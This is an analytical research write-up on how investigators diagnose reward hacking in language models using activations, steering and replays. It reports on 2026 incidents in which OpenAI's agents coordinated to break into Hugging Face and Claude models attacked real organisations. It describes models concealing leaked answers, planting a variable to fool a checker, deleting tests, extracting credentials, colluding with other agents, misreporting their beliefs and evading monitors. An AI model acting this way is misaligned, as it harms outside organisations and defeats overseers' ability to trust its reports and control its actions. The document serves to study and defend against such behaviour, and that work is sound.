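Investigators can check whether a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its behaviour by comparing runs in which it mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't. In the investor email task, Kimi K2.5 behaved almost identically in both. The researchers think it had noticed that the scene was artificial but hadn't worked out what they were measuring, so it would have had no clear way to adjust its behaviour. This is reassuring about that task, but the comparison relies on the model writing down its suspicions. A model that suspects a test without mentioning it might behave well to pass, or misbehave because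 it thinks the scene calls for it. More replays wouldn't reveal either problem, because each would present the same artificial scene.

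## What can a model's internal activity add?

A model's activations may contain evidence that it suspected it was being tested, or recognised that it was breaking a rule, even when the transcript contains none. The activations consist of thousands of numbers for each token, and the hard part is working out what they represent.

Even if the activations show that the working-days agent represented the idea "this is a fake solution" while it wrote the lookup table, they don't show that the idea affected the agent's choice. To find out whether it did, the investigator has to change the representation and see whether the agent still writes the table.

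### Ways of reading activations

The simplest tool is a linear probe. The investigator collects activations from texts that involve a concept and texts that don't, then fits a formula that separates the two groups. For a new activation h, the probe's estimate is

p = σ(w · h + b),

where w and b are the fitted numbers and σ converts the result into a probability. Probes are cheap enough to run on every token, but they answer only the question the investigator thought to ask. They can also learn the wrong distinction. If all the hacking examples include a test file and none of the honest ones do, the probe may just recognise test files. Probes detect correlations rather than causal variables, as *Open problems in mechanistic interpretability* puts it.

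A sparse autoencoder doesn't require the investigator to choose a concept in advance. It is a network that learns to rebuild each activation from a large dictionary of directions:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ.

The directions d are the same for every text, and the strengths f change from token to token and are nearly all zero. Researchers call each direction a feature and name it by reading the passages that activate it most strongly, so the names are interpretations. The dictionary may also lack a feature for the concept that matters.

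The template lens, or T-lens, scores an activation against single words. Researchers average the activations that come just before a given word in a large body of text, then measure how closely a new activation resembles that average. A high score for "probably" in a passage without any hedging would suggest unstated doubt but wouldn't show what the doubt was about.

A natural language autoencoder turns an activation into a paragraph of text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built each autoencoder from two copies of the model under study. One copy receives an activation h and writes a description. The other reads only the description and produces an estimate ĥ of the activation. Training reduces the average squared error ‖h − ĥ‖², and the trained autoencoders recovered 60% to 80% of the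 variation in the activations. The descriptions are useful early in an investigation because reading them doesn't require a hypothesis.

The reconstruction error is itself a proxy reward, because a description can score well on it without being true or even readable. In some early runs, the descriptions became garbled while the reconstruction improved. The researchers largely prevented this by first training both copies on ordinary summaries.

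### Testing whether a representation matters

The usual causal test is steering, in which researchers add or subtract a direction in the activations as the model runs and check whether the behaviour becomes more or less common. OpenAI's sparse autoencoders typically have about two million features, far too many to test one by one, so *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) first estimates which ones are likely to matter.

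They start with a prompt that sometimes leads to the behaviour and sometimes doesn't, and collect one completion of each kind. Let L be the negative log probability of a completion, a the activation at one token of the prompt, and ā the average activation over many other prompts. If researchers reset a feature with direction d to its average level, L would change by approximately

ΔL ≈ −(g · d)((a − ā) · d),

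where g is the gradient of L with respect to the activation. Suppose g · d = −0.5 and the feature is 3 units above its average. Then ΔL is 1.5, so resetting the feature should make the completion about 4.5 times less likely. If ΔL is 1.4 for the completion without the behaviour, the feature supports both about equally and explains little. If it is −0.5, the difference is 2, and the feature is a good candidate.

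The formula is only an approximation, because the gradient may change as the feature does, so Dupre la Tour and Mossing steered with the 100 highest-ranked features and had GPT-5 grade the results. They tried the method on two behaviours, neither of which was reward hacking. They compared 35 pairs of completions from a model that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on inaccurate health information, and 148 pairs from another that sometimes validated a simulated user's beliefs in an undesirable way.

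In both cases, attribution found more features that could change the behaviour than the simpler method of picking the features whose activity differed most between the misaligned model and an aligned one. A feature's presence is therefore a poor guide to whether it causes the behaviour, even when it clearly distinguishes a misaligned model from an aligned one.

The same feature ranked first for both behaviours. It responds to provocative, emotionally charged writing, and amplifying it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. The feature can therefore produce these behaviours, but amplification may push it well beyond its level in any real run. Suppressing a feature in the misaligned model comes closer to testing whether the model's behaviour depended on that feature.

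Steering in either direction can also have the same effect. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes an example. An early version of the model had to submit a signed code change but lacked the credentials to do so. It searched the computer for them and eventually tried to extract them from another program's memory. A feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active during the search and peaked when the model proposed the most intrusive tools.

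When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model did not consider searching memory and worked on the task by ordinary means. When they amplified it strongly, the model also searched less, because it often declared the task unsafe and refused. Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the risky action and its wrongness, so weak activation leads the model to consider the action while strong activation leads it to refuse. If so, finding the feature active in a transcript doesn't show whether it made the action more or less likely.

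This result is also relevant to Lindsey's idea of a "split-brained" model, whose negative judgement of an action needn't affect its choice. Here the representation did affect the choice when it was strong enough, but in the original run it was active and the model still took the action.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested more directly whether a model acted for the sake of a score. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but its instructions also contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the descriptions of its activations referred to it, most clearly at the token that closed the formula.

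The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in these descriptions and converted the original and edited versions back into activations. They then added the difference between the two to Opus's activation at that token. This made Opus give odd numbers more often than adding a random vector did. The edit changed only the part of the description about the reward, so Opus's representation of the reward probably influenced its choice of number.

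The experiment is good evidence that Opus acted because of the score, though only in a toy setting. Small changes to the prompt altered the result, and the experiment did not seem to work on the public version of Opus. It also does not show whether Opus recognised a violation, because Opus may have read the formula as an instruction that overrode the request.

Similar methods can help investigate whether a model suspected a test without saying so, which replays can't reveal. In Anthropic's automated safety tests of Mythos Preview, 7.6% of the model's turns showed awareness of being tested, mostly without any mention in the text. In a separate experiment on an early version, Anthropic suppressed directions associated with this awareness. Misaligned behaviour increased moderately, mainly because the model cooperated more with users who wanted to misuse it. Suppressing random directions had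 less effect. An investigator could use the same test to find out whether a model hacked its reward because it thought the task was only an exercise.

### Monitoring activations for reward hacking

Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, tried to detect reward hacking while a model was still writing. They fine-tuned six versions each of three small open-weight models (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1-8B and Falcon3-7B). Examples of reward hacking made up between 0% and 100% of the training data, depending on the version, and ordinary instructions made up the rest.

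The monitor passes activations from the last four layers through sparse autoencoders and then through probes, which give each token a probability of hacking. It flags a response if these probabilities average at least 0.5. It was trained only on the 0% and 100% versions, so the four mixed versions tested whether it would work on new models. The table gives its F1 scores for responses without written reasoning.

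| Share of hacking data | Falcon | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 5% | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
| 10% | 0.868 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
| 50% | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.868 |
| 90% | 0.868 | 0.941 | 0.862 |
| 100% | 0.903 | 0.961 | 0.784 |

These scores measure agreement with GPT-4o, because the researchers treated its judgements of the finished answers as the truth. The monitor's score therefore falls if it catches a hack that GPT-4o misses. This makes the study a poor test of whether activations can reveal hacks that aren't visible in the text, which is the main reason to read them.

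F1 scores also depend on how common hacking is. If GPT-4o labels a share p of the answers as hacks, a monitor that flags every answer has an F1 of 2p/(1 + p), which is 0.89 when p = 0.8. The perfect scores in the top row probably mean only that neither the monitor nor GPT-4o found any hacks.

The probes also learned to tell which version of a model had produced an activation, not which answers were hacks, so they may detect some general effect of the fine-tuning, such as a change in style, that is present even when the model answers honestly. The monitor's average probability rose with the share of hacking data, but that would happen whether the probes were detecting hacks or only this general effect.

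The timing of the signal may be more useful for diagnosis than the verdict on whether the model hacked. When the models wrote out their reasoning, the signal was strongest early in Llama and towards the end in Qwen. An investigator could use such a pattern to choose where to restart a run, then resample from that point to test whether the hack was already settled.

### Suspected hacks in Claude Mythos Preview

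Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview presents transcripts of several suspected hacks, all from early versions of the model, alongside evidence from the model's internal activity. In one case, the model had to estimate a quantity without reading the database records that contained the answer. While fixing an unrelated problem, it wrote a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. The model submitted that number without disclosing the leak. It also widened the confidence interval to make the result look less suspicious, reasoning that the interval should be "tight but not implausibly tight".

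The transcript alone is strong evidence of deliberate concealment, since the model wrote down why it was choosing the interval. The activations mostly confirm this. Features for avoiding suspicion and strategic manipulation were active as the model constructed the interval, and the natural language autoencoder's descriptions referred to cheating in a way that kept plausible deniability.

The activations add more about the beginning of the episode. No concerning features were active when the model wrote the search, but features for cheating and for having privileged information became strongly active once the answer appeared. This is evidence that the leak was an accident and that the model decided to exploit it afterwards. However, inactive features are weaker evidence than active ones, because the autoencoder may have no feature for what the model was doing.

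In another case, Mythos Preview had to complete a task without macros, which are small programs that automate steps in another application. It used macros anyway, and at the top of its script it set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true. The variable had no function in the script. The model gave no reason for what it did and wrote nothing about grading, but descriptions of its activations at that point mentioned misleading an automatic checker.

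Anyone who saw the useless variable might guess the same thing, so the descriptions make an already plausible hypothesis more likely. Anthropic did not test whether the hidden reasoning about a grader affected what the model wrote. An experiment could test this by suppressing the representation of that reasoning just before the model writes the variable and checking whether the variable still appears.

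The two main tools gave different results in a case like the working-days example. The model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke another test, so it deleted that test's file, arguing that "removing a file is different" from modifying one. It then reported that all five tests passed and didn't mention the deletion.

The natural language autoencoder's descriptions referred to a grader at about 10% of the tokens, and some mentioned worry about a penalty for deleting tests. The sparse autoencoder had a feature for knowingly breaking rules that was active during the deletion, but it had no active feature for grading. Anthropic trusts the descriptions because they recurred so often, and suspects that its sparse autoencoder was too small to have learned a feature for grading. That is reasonable, but the model's instructions stated that most of its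 reward came from passing the tests, so some of the descriptions may reflect what the model had read rather than what it was planning.

Anthropic also used features to find suspicious runs. It regularly sampled transcripts from training and flagged those in which a worrying feature was more active than in 99% of a comparison set. A language model then grouped the flagged transcripts and removed those in which Mythos Preview was only reading about a concept or writing fiction. In one of the remaining runs, the model searched the file system for grading files and eventually found them. The researchers found this run through the feature for strategic manipulation, but the search commands in the transcript showed what the model had done.

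### Which causes internal evidence can separate

These readings are mainly useful for diagnosing deliberate exploitation, because they may show that a model represented its grader, or recognised a violation, while it was acting. Extremal and causal failures depend on the relationship between the reward and the true objective, and Wang and colleagues define the proxy gap without reference to activations. Suppose two working-days agents have identical activations and write identical lookup tables. If the grader secretly tests only one table on fresh dates, that table fails and the other passes, and nothing inside the agents explains the difference.

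The activations can still suggest where to look for a flaw in the reward. If descriptions of the agent's activations repeatedly included the idea that reviewers like confident reports, the investigator could score pairs of reports that differed only in confidence. When the grader is a neural network, its activations are useful too, as in Miao and colleagues' test for unusual answers.

Even deliberate exploitation can't be diagnosed just from finding that the model represents the grader, because an honest programmer also thinks about tests. Recognition of a violation is more specific evidence, but the tools may not distinguish it from related ideas. A safety filter once blocked Mythos Preview from adding a dangerous permission setting to a script, and the model planned a workaround in which the user would add the setting later. Features for secrecy, evasion and policy violations became active,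 but the natural language autoencoder's descriptions presented the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concludes that the features tracked the act of getting round a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong.

A model can also represent an acceptable action as wrong. In one training task, Mythos Preview had to delete some files, but a bug had removed its deletion tool, so it emptied the files instead. A feature for guilt and shame activated, although Anthropic considered the solution valid. The feature may show how the model regarded its action, but investigators have to compare the action with what the designers wanted to decide whether it was a hack.

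The order in which concepts appear in a model's activations can help distinguish a plan from an afterthought. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. Opus reported 491 as the result and didn't mention the conflict. Descriptions of its activations referred to deception only at the token where it gave the answer. The researchers concluded that Opus had noticed the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive.

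Attribution graphs, which estimate how features contribute to a particular output, supported this reading. They showed that Opus had worked out 491 while reading the question and relied on that answer more than on the calculator's. Together, the two methods offer a simple explanation for what looked like deliberate misreporting.

### Invented details and repeated text

Natural language autoencoders often produce false descriptions. One, given a passage about Korean historical records, named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about details, and that true claims were more likely to recur across neighbouring tokens. But they could check only claims about the text the model had read. Nobody can check claims about what the model was thinking this way, so the error rate for the claims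 that matter most to an investigator is unknown.

An accurate description can also add nothing to what the transcript already shows. When Fraser-Taliente's team looked for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected a test, their method flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing tests. Anthropic acknowledges the same problem in its investigation of an incident involving Claude Mythos 5, where descriptions of the model "building a justification for continuing" may only have summarised its answer, which gave such a justification.

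One possible control is to feed the same transcript to an earlier version of the model, which didn't write it. If the descriptions are the same for both versions, they may reflect the text rather than anything distinctive about the model that acted. This seems feasible because the tool appears to work across versions of a model, although Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did not study that carefully.

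The tool can also miss things. In a test where Opus had the chance to blackmail an engineer, the model's own text revealed suspicion of a test more often than the descriptions did. The researchers had sampled only 50 tokens from each long response, and even the descriptions of tokens next to an explicit statement of suspicion often showed no sign of it. Each description runs to about 500 tokens, so reading one for every token is rarely practical, and beyond about 10,000 tokens of transcript the investigator has to choose which passages to examine. The choice of layer also matters. In an auditing game, descriptions from just before the middle of the network revealed a model's hidden objective, but those from a later layer didn't.

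Anthropic currently trusts a model's written reasoning and its answers to follow-up questions more than readings of its activations, because researchers have more experience interpreting the first two. That may have to change. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

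Partly for this reason, Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from trying to explain networks completely to work that should improve safety within six to 18 months, including investigations of incidents. Some of the company's monitors are now built on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey does not consider these tools reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

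## What did the two largest investigations of 2026 establish?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had attacked real organisations during tests of the models' hacking skills. Researchers had developed most of their diagnostic methods on artificial tasks, but now had to explain runs that nobody had designed for study.

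### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well a model can attack software. Each task names one vulnerability in a program, and the agent has to use that vulnerability to retrieve a secret string called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone, without internet access.

Some of the agents found that they could leave messages for each other in a shared store of software packages, which they also used to reach the internet. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on this message board. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's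 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and nearly all the others on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The trouble began with tasks the agents couldn't do. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be exploited through the named vulnerability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models before the incident, though some of these may be possible but very hard. The 198 tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

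Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task from public information, without exploiting anything. But they had also read the benchmark's paper, and concluded from it that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so an agent could have earned a perfect score by submitting the calculated flag. Instead, the agents spent days looking for ways to pass the check they expected, and they attacked Hugging Face largely to try to find out how that check worked.

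The real grader rewarded having the flag, which normally accompanies a successful attack but doesn't require one. This causal failure is a serious flaw, but it can't explain the break-in, because the agents thought OpenAI had closed that loophole. An investigator who examined only the real grader would have drawn the wrong conclusion, because explaining what the agents did requires knowing what they believed about the grader.

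### What the agents wanted

Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research. They had a language model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour and label every motive each agent expressed.

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution, or records of other agents' runs | 89 |
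| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Looking around for anything useful | 44 |
| Doing a job that another agent had assigned, or a share of the group's work | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The language model also chose a main motive for each agent, which was understanding the scorer for about 60% of agents and finding solutions or other agents' runs for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check the labels carefully. They also warn that the two motives were often hard to separate, because an agent might want another run's record for some purpose other than copying its solution.

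OpenAI names looking up solutions online as a primary driver of the incident. It also describes the agents' mistaken theory about the grader, which it calls a "failed metagame", and reports that this theory led many of them to keep attacking Hugging Face days after they had found the correct flag. The two accounts differ mainly in how much weight they give each motive.

The outside investigators' explanation seems more convincing because many agents were already confident that their task had no proper solution, so they had little reason to search for one. Which explanation is right also affects the fix. Keeping answers off the internet would stop an agent from copying one, but an agent trying to fool a scorer would still look for information about the scorer.

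There is strong evidence that the agents knew they were breaking the rules. Their instructions restricted them to the named vulnerability and warned that any other approach would fail. In a check of 10 to 30 transcripts, agents often wrote that what they were doing was unintended, and none concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One noted that "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope", then continued because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. A few agents refused to take part. Across all transcripts, only three to six agents considered alerting a human, and none did.

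It is less clear that each agent acted to raise its own score. Some risked or ended their own runs to gather information for the others. One still had a very large budget left when other agents urged it to stop and run an experiment for them. It agreed, reasoning that its own prospects were probably "already near zero". Wanting a high score explains the group's goal, but a tendency to cooperate seems necessary to explain some individual choices. One OpenAI researcher told the investigators that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain settings, which might explain this tendency.

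The incident therefore meets the conditions for deliberate exploitation better than almost any other documented case, except that the exploitation failed. It provides little evidence about extremal failure. OpenAI found that agents with more reasoning effort were more likely to use the message board, but that finding concerns effort within a run, not the optimisation pressure that produced the model. A proper test would give the same tasks to successive training checkpoints.

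The investigators also couldn't run the most useful edited replay, in which they would have told the agents that the scorer looked only at the flag. If the agents wanted to get past the imagined check, this should have ended the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model after the incident, so neither the outside investigators nor OpenAI's own researchers could query it.

In a broader experiment, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym, then repeated the test with the system prompt and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold. The setting clearly matters, but the experiment changed too many things at once to show which of them caused the drop.

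### How complete the records were

The investigators worked from about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' full reasoning, and a copy of the message board. To find out how much was missing, they picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the agent that wrote each one. They identified the agent for 99 messages and the exact action for 93. From this they estimate that their transcripts cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

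Many transcripts lack short stretches and some break off early, and the missing parts could still matter. A large group of agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment on July 12, for reasons the investigators couldn't establish. Nobody knows what those agents would have submitted. Wijk and colleagues also estimate that agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts, in small and obvious tests, whereas OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see.

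The investigators' conclusions depended heavily on which transcripts they saw. During their first two visits to OpenAI, they had about 285, which the company had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. These contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. The word "PHASEONE" kept appearing in messages, and the investigators took it for a stage in a large project. On their third visit, they received a set that OpenAI had selected with a simple search for any agent that used the board. They then discovered that PHASEONE was usually the name of an agent, which had been assigning work to hundreds of others.

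### AI systems as analysts

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read in their six days at OpenAI. The three relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. They checked what they could but had to accept much of it without verifying it.

Some of the errors they caught were serious. The model overlooked a large amount of data when preparing one graph, and in another case it invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. For example, one agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive.

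GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. The investigators didn't notice it lying to them, but they aren't confident they would have caught it. Giving some of the same transcripts to another developer's model would be a useful check, although that model might accept claims in the transcripts just as readily.

Anthropic found the same weakness in one of its own monitors, which uses Claude Opus 4.8 to review transcripts for sabotage and recklessness. In a test on the run in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because Mythos 5's reasoning led it to treat the systems as simulated. It flagged about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning. But in another of the Claude incidents, the monitor could detect the harm only because the model had written about it in its reasoning, so an analysing model should probably read each transcript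 both with and without the reasoning.

The exact percentages in the motive figures for the 100 agents depend on a reader that may have been too sympathetic. We can still be fairly sure that interest in the scorer was widespread, because the agents' messages and the projects they worked on are also evidence of it.

### The four Claude incidents

The Claude incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, which also ask a model to break into a target and retrieve a flag. One outside partner had built all the exercises. The instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

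| Model | What it did | How it described the systems it attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security company's database | Simulated |
| An internal research model | Broke into an outside organisation's system after its own target had shut down | Simulated, until it recognised a real company |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target | Real, but part of the exercise |
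| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into an outside system after accidentally making its own target unreachable | Part of the exercise |

The incidents were difficult to find. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four incidents. It missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth, which was found in August when the company was gathering material for METR. A later scan of 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity.

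In its first report, on July 30, Anthropic described the three incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment. It said Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. In September, the company said it was no longer confident in that explanation. It had relied solely on Claude's own statements about what it believed, and it now thought Claude had reasoned its way to a convenient conclusion despite considerable evidence against it. Anthropic's new diagnosis is that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and were willing to risk harm to complete their task.

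### Testing what Mythos 5 believed

Anthropic studied the Mythos 5 run with almost every available method.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Show each tool output to a fresh copy of the model, without the rest of the run | The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be evidence of a real system. During the run, Mythos 5 described about 1% that way. |
| Strengthen the evidence of a real system just before the decision to upload the package | Statements that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. Actions outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. |
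| State outright that the system is on the public internet | No replay uploaded the package by the original route. In 22%, the model looked for a simulated alternative. |
| Remind the model which systems it may touch | 90% of replays stopped at once if the reminder came last in the context, and 40% if it came three turns earlier. |
| Interrupt the run and ask whether real systems might be affected | About 88% of answers acknowledged this shortly after the model chose its plan, but almost none did when it published the package. |
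| Read the activations | Signs of uncertainty were present at 11.6% of positions where the model called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% elsewhere. |

The 79% and 1% figures aren't quite comparable, because Anthropic asked the fresh copies directly whether each output looked real, whereas Mythos 5 often had no reason to comment. In 27% of cases, it didn't address whether the output was real. But this explains very little of the gap, because even among the outputs it did comment on, Mythos 5 treated only about 1.5% as real.

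A better objection is that Mythos 5 had been told it was in a simulation, and a sensible reader would give that some weight. If an agent is 99% sure it is in a simulation and then sees an output that is four times as likely to come from a real system, it should raise its probability that the system is real from 1% to only about 4%. An agent with no prior opinion would go from 50% to 80% on the same evidence.

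This can excuse the model's early reasoning but not its later reasoning. After five independent outputs of that kind, the first agent should be about 91% sure that the system is real. The outputs in an actual run aren't fully independent, since a sufficiently elaborate simulation would imitate all of them. Settling the matter requires a test that a simulation would probably fail, and Mythos 5 never tested its environment systematically.

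The experiment with stronger evidence is more informative about what caused the behaviour. If Mythos 5 went ahead because it thought the target was simulated, doubting this should have made it more cautious. It expressed far more doubt but behaved much as before. In one replay, it wrote that it was looking at either the real package index or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

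Mythos 5's beliefs did matter, however, because it abandoned the original route when a message stated plainly that the system was real. Together, these results suggest that the model was prepared to act while unsure whether it would harm anyone, but mostly unwilling to act once told the target was real. This looks more like recklessness than feigned ignorance. But a message saying that a host is "not an emulated service" is an odd thing to find in a tool's output, and the model may instead have taken it as a warning to stop.

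Anthropic thinks the reminder's fading effect shows momentum, meaning that the model kept going mainly because it was already going. The replays support this, but when the reminder came three turns earlier, the transcript also showed the model ignoring it for three turns. Mythos 5 may have concluded that the reminder didn't apply, or continued for the sake of consistency, as DeepSeek R1 seems to have done after reading about an earlier copy's deception.

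The model's answers are hard to accept as honest reports of a settled belief. It acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when the question was presented as a private note, compared with 13% otherwise. When the researchers followed up an admission of possible harm by asking why it was continuing, it took back the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered the figure to 1% or 2% when asked why it was going ahead, although it had seen no new evidence.

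The internal evidence adds little to this. Descriptions of the model's activations suggested that the environment was real at 44 of the 234 actions where the model explicitly called it simulated. But these tool-generated descriptions sometimes contain made-up details, and the difference in signs of uncertainty was small. Anthropic regards these results as inconclusive on their own, which seems right.

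We can conclude that Mythos 5 could recognise a real system and that its reasoning during the run was biased towards continuing. The tests don't establish that it knew it was attacking real organisations. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

The situation alone doesn't explain the attack either. When Anthropic gave several models the transcript up to the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan, Claude Opus 5 declined to proceed every time, while Mythos 5 declined about 23% of the time. Anthropic looked in training for the source of this difference but found no single root cause.

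### Similar attacks with different explanations

The same kinds of edit affected Opus 4.7 very differently. It already accepted that its target was a real company, and adding a record of the company's registration made no difference. It still engaged with the target in about two-thirds of replays. A notice on the company's system that access wasn't permitted reduced this to 23%, and that engagement was mostly limited to reading. A direct prohibition from the operator reduced engagement to zero.

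Opus 4.7 therefore seems to have acted on the assumption that it had permission. When the researchers asked whether it had authorisation, it said yes 75% of the time. When they then asked who had authorised it, it always conceded that its actions weren't permitted. It could have reached that conclusion during the run, but it hardly ever considered the question.

The internal research model tried harder to find out where it was. After its target disappeared, it used about 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet was real, and wrongly concluded it was inside a complete replica. When Anthropic replayed that part of the run, the model reached the same conclusion 75% of the time.

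Its later decision to stop seems to have been lucky. The model called off its attack after recognising the name of a real company, but it did so in only 5.5% of replays, each of which ran for up to ten actions. If every ten actions had brought an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have had about a two-in-three chance of stopping within 200 actions. If its decisions were closely correlated, it could have gone on indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth. The company's name did affect the decision, since the model never stopped when the researchers used a fictitious name instead.

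In the most useful replays, the researchers added an instruction that this model could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. It gave up within four turns in every replay that started when it discovered its target was gone, and within ten turns in 40% of those that started later, when it was reasoning about whether the internet was real. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task eight times, but another configuration error made the exit command fail.

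The clearest link between these incidents and the one at OpenAI is an unachievable task. Two of the Claude models had lost their targets, Opus 4.7 had failed to find its flag after about 1,800 actions, and most of the tasks OpenAI's agents discussed had never been solved. Mythos 5 is a possible exception, because its plan may have resembled the exercise's intended solution. Only the replays of the research model test whether being stuck caused the behaviour. They show that offering the model an exit early enough would probably have prevented its attack.

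Anthropic also built simulated versions of the exercises, in which the only solution lay outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. These runs are much less informative about motive, because whenever a model did serious harm, it had written that the situation was in some way fake, and this time it was correct.

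### Were the Claude incidents reward hacking?

The attack on Hugging Face was at least an attempt at reward hacking, because the agents were trying to get credit for tasks they hadn't solved. The Claude models, by contrast, were looking for the flags they had been asked to find. They caused harm in the process, but Anthropic found no sign that they had any goal beyond the assigned task. The outside organisations they broke into had nothing to do with the exercises, so the break-ins couldn't have improved their scores.

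The AI Security Institute and Gray Swan use broader definitions of cheating, which also cover going out of bounds. Even under these definitions, the Claude cases are less clear than the OpenAI one, because the instructions didn't specify which systems were in scope, only that the models had no internet access.

The designers wanted a demonstration of skill inside a closed exercise, and a flag taken from a real company's computers would have passed the grader without providing one. Opus 4.7's attack could therefore be called reward hacking, but a definition that broad would cover almost any reckless pursuit of a goal and be of little help in choosing a repair. A better grader would have detected the ExploitGym agents' calculated flags, but it would not have stopped Opus 4.7 from attacking a company that it wrongly thought it had permission to attack.

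The two kinds of behaviour may still have a common origin. Anthropic suspects that models which learn to hack rewards in training also become more willing to cross other boundaries. It built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack and tested eight of its production models in it. None carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that the company had deliberately trained to hack rewards did in 38% of runs. Even if the Claude incidents have the same origin, it makes sense to describe them as reckless pursuit of an assigned task, because that is what developers have to prevent.

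None of the tests on the Claude models compared their scores with their true performance at different levels of training, so the tests provide no evidence for or against extremal failure. There is no sign of causal failure. A grader that rewards only the flag is vulnerable to it, but the attacks didn't exploit that weakness. On deliberate exploitation, the models were clearly trying to complete their tasks, but the evidence that they recognised a violation is mixed for Mythos 5 and weak for the others.

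### What outside investigators may see and say

The quality of these findings depends partly on what the companies allowed. OpenAI set the dates for the outside investigation and agreed with the investigators on seven questions. The investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other information that wasn't public. Their private report quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, and OpenAI let them publish only 30 of those extracts word for word. Wijk and colleagues state that the company removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they say so. They accepted no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

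The investigation's main weakness is its narrow scope. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the investigators to examine only July 7 to 13. The formal period began on June 26, but nearly everything they reviewed came from that week. This left out most of the earlier warning signs. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed or failed to act on several of them. By the company's account, in late May one of its teams had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On June 27, staff traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop it.

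The agreement also excluded three questions on METR's list for such investigations: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The outside report can therefore describe what the agents did and the reasons they gave, but only OpenAI has examined where the behaviour came from.

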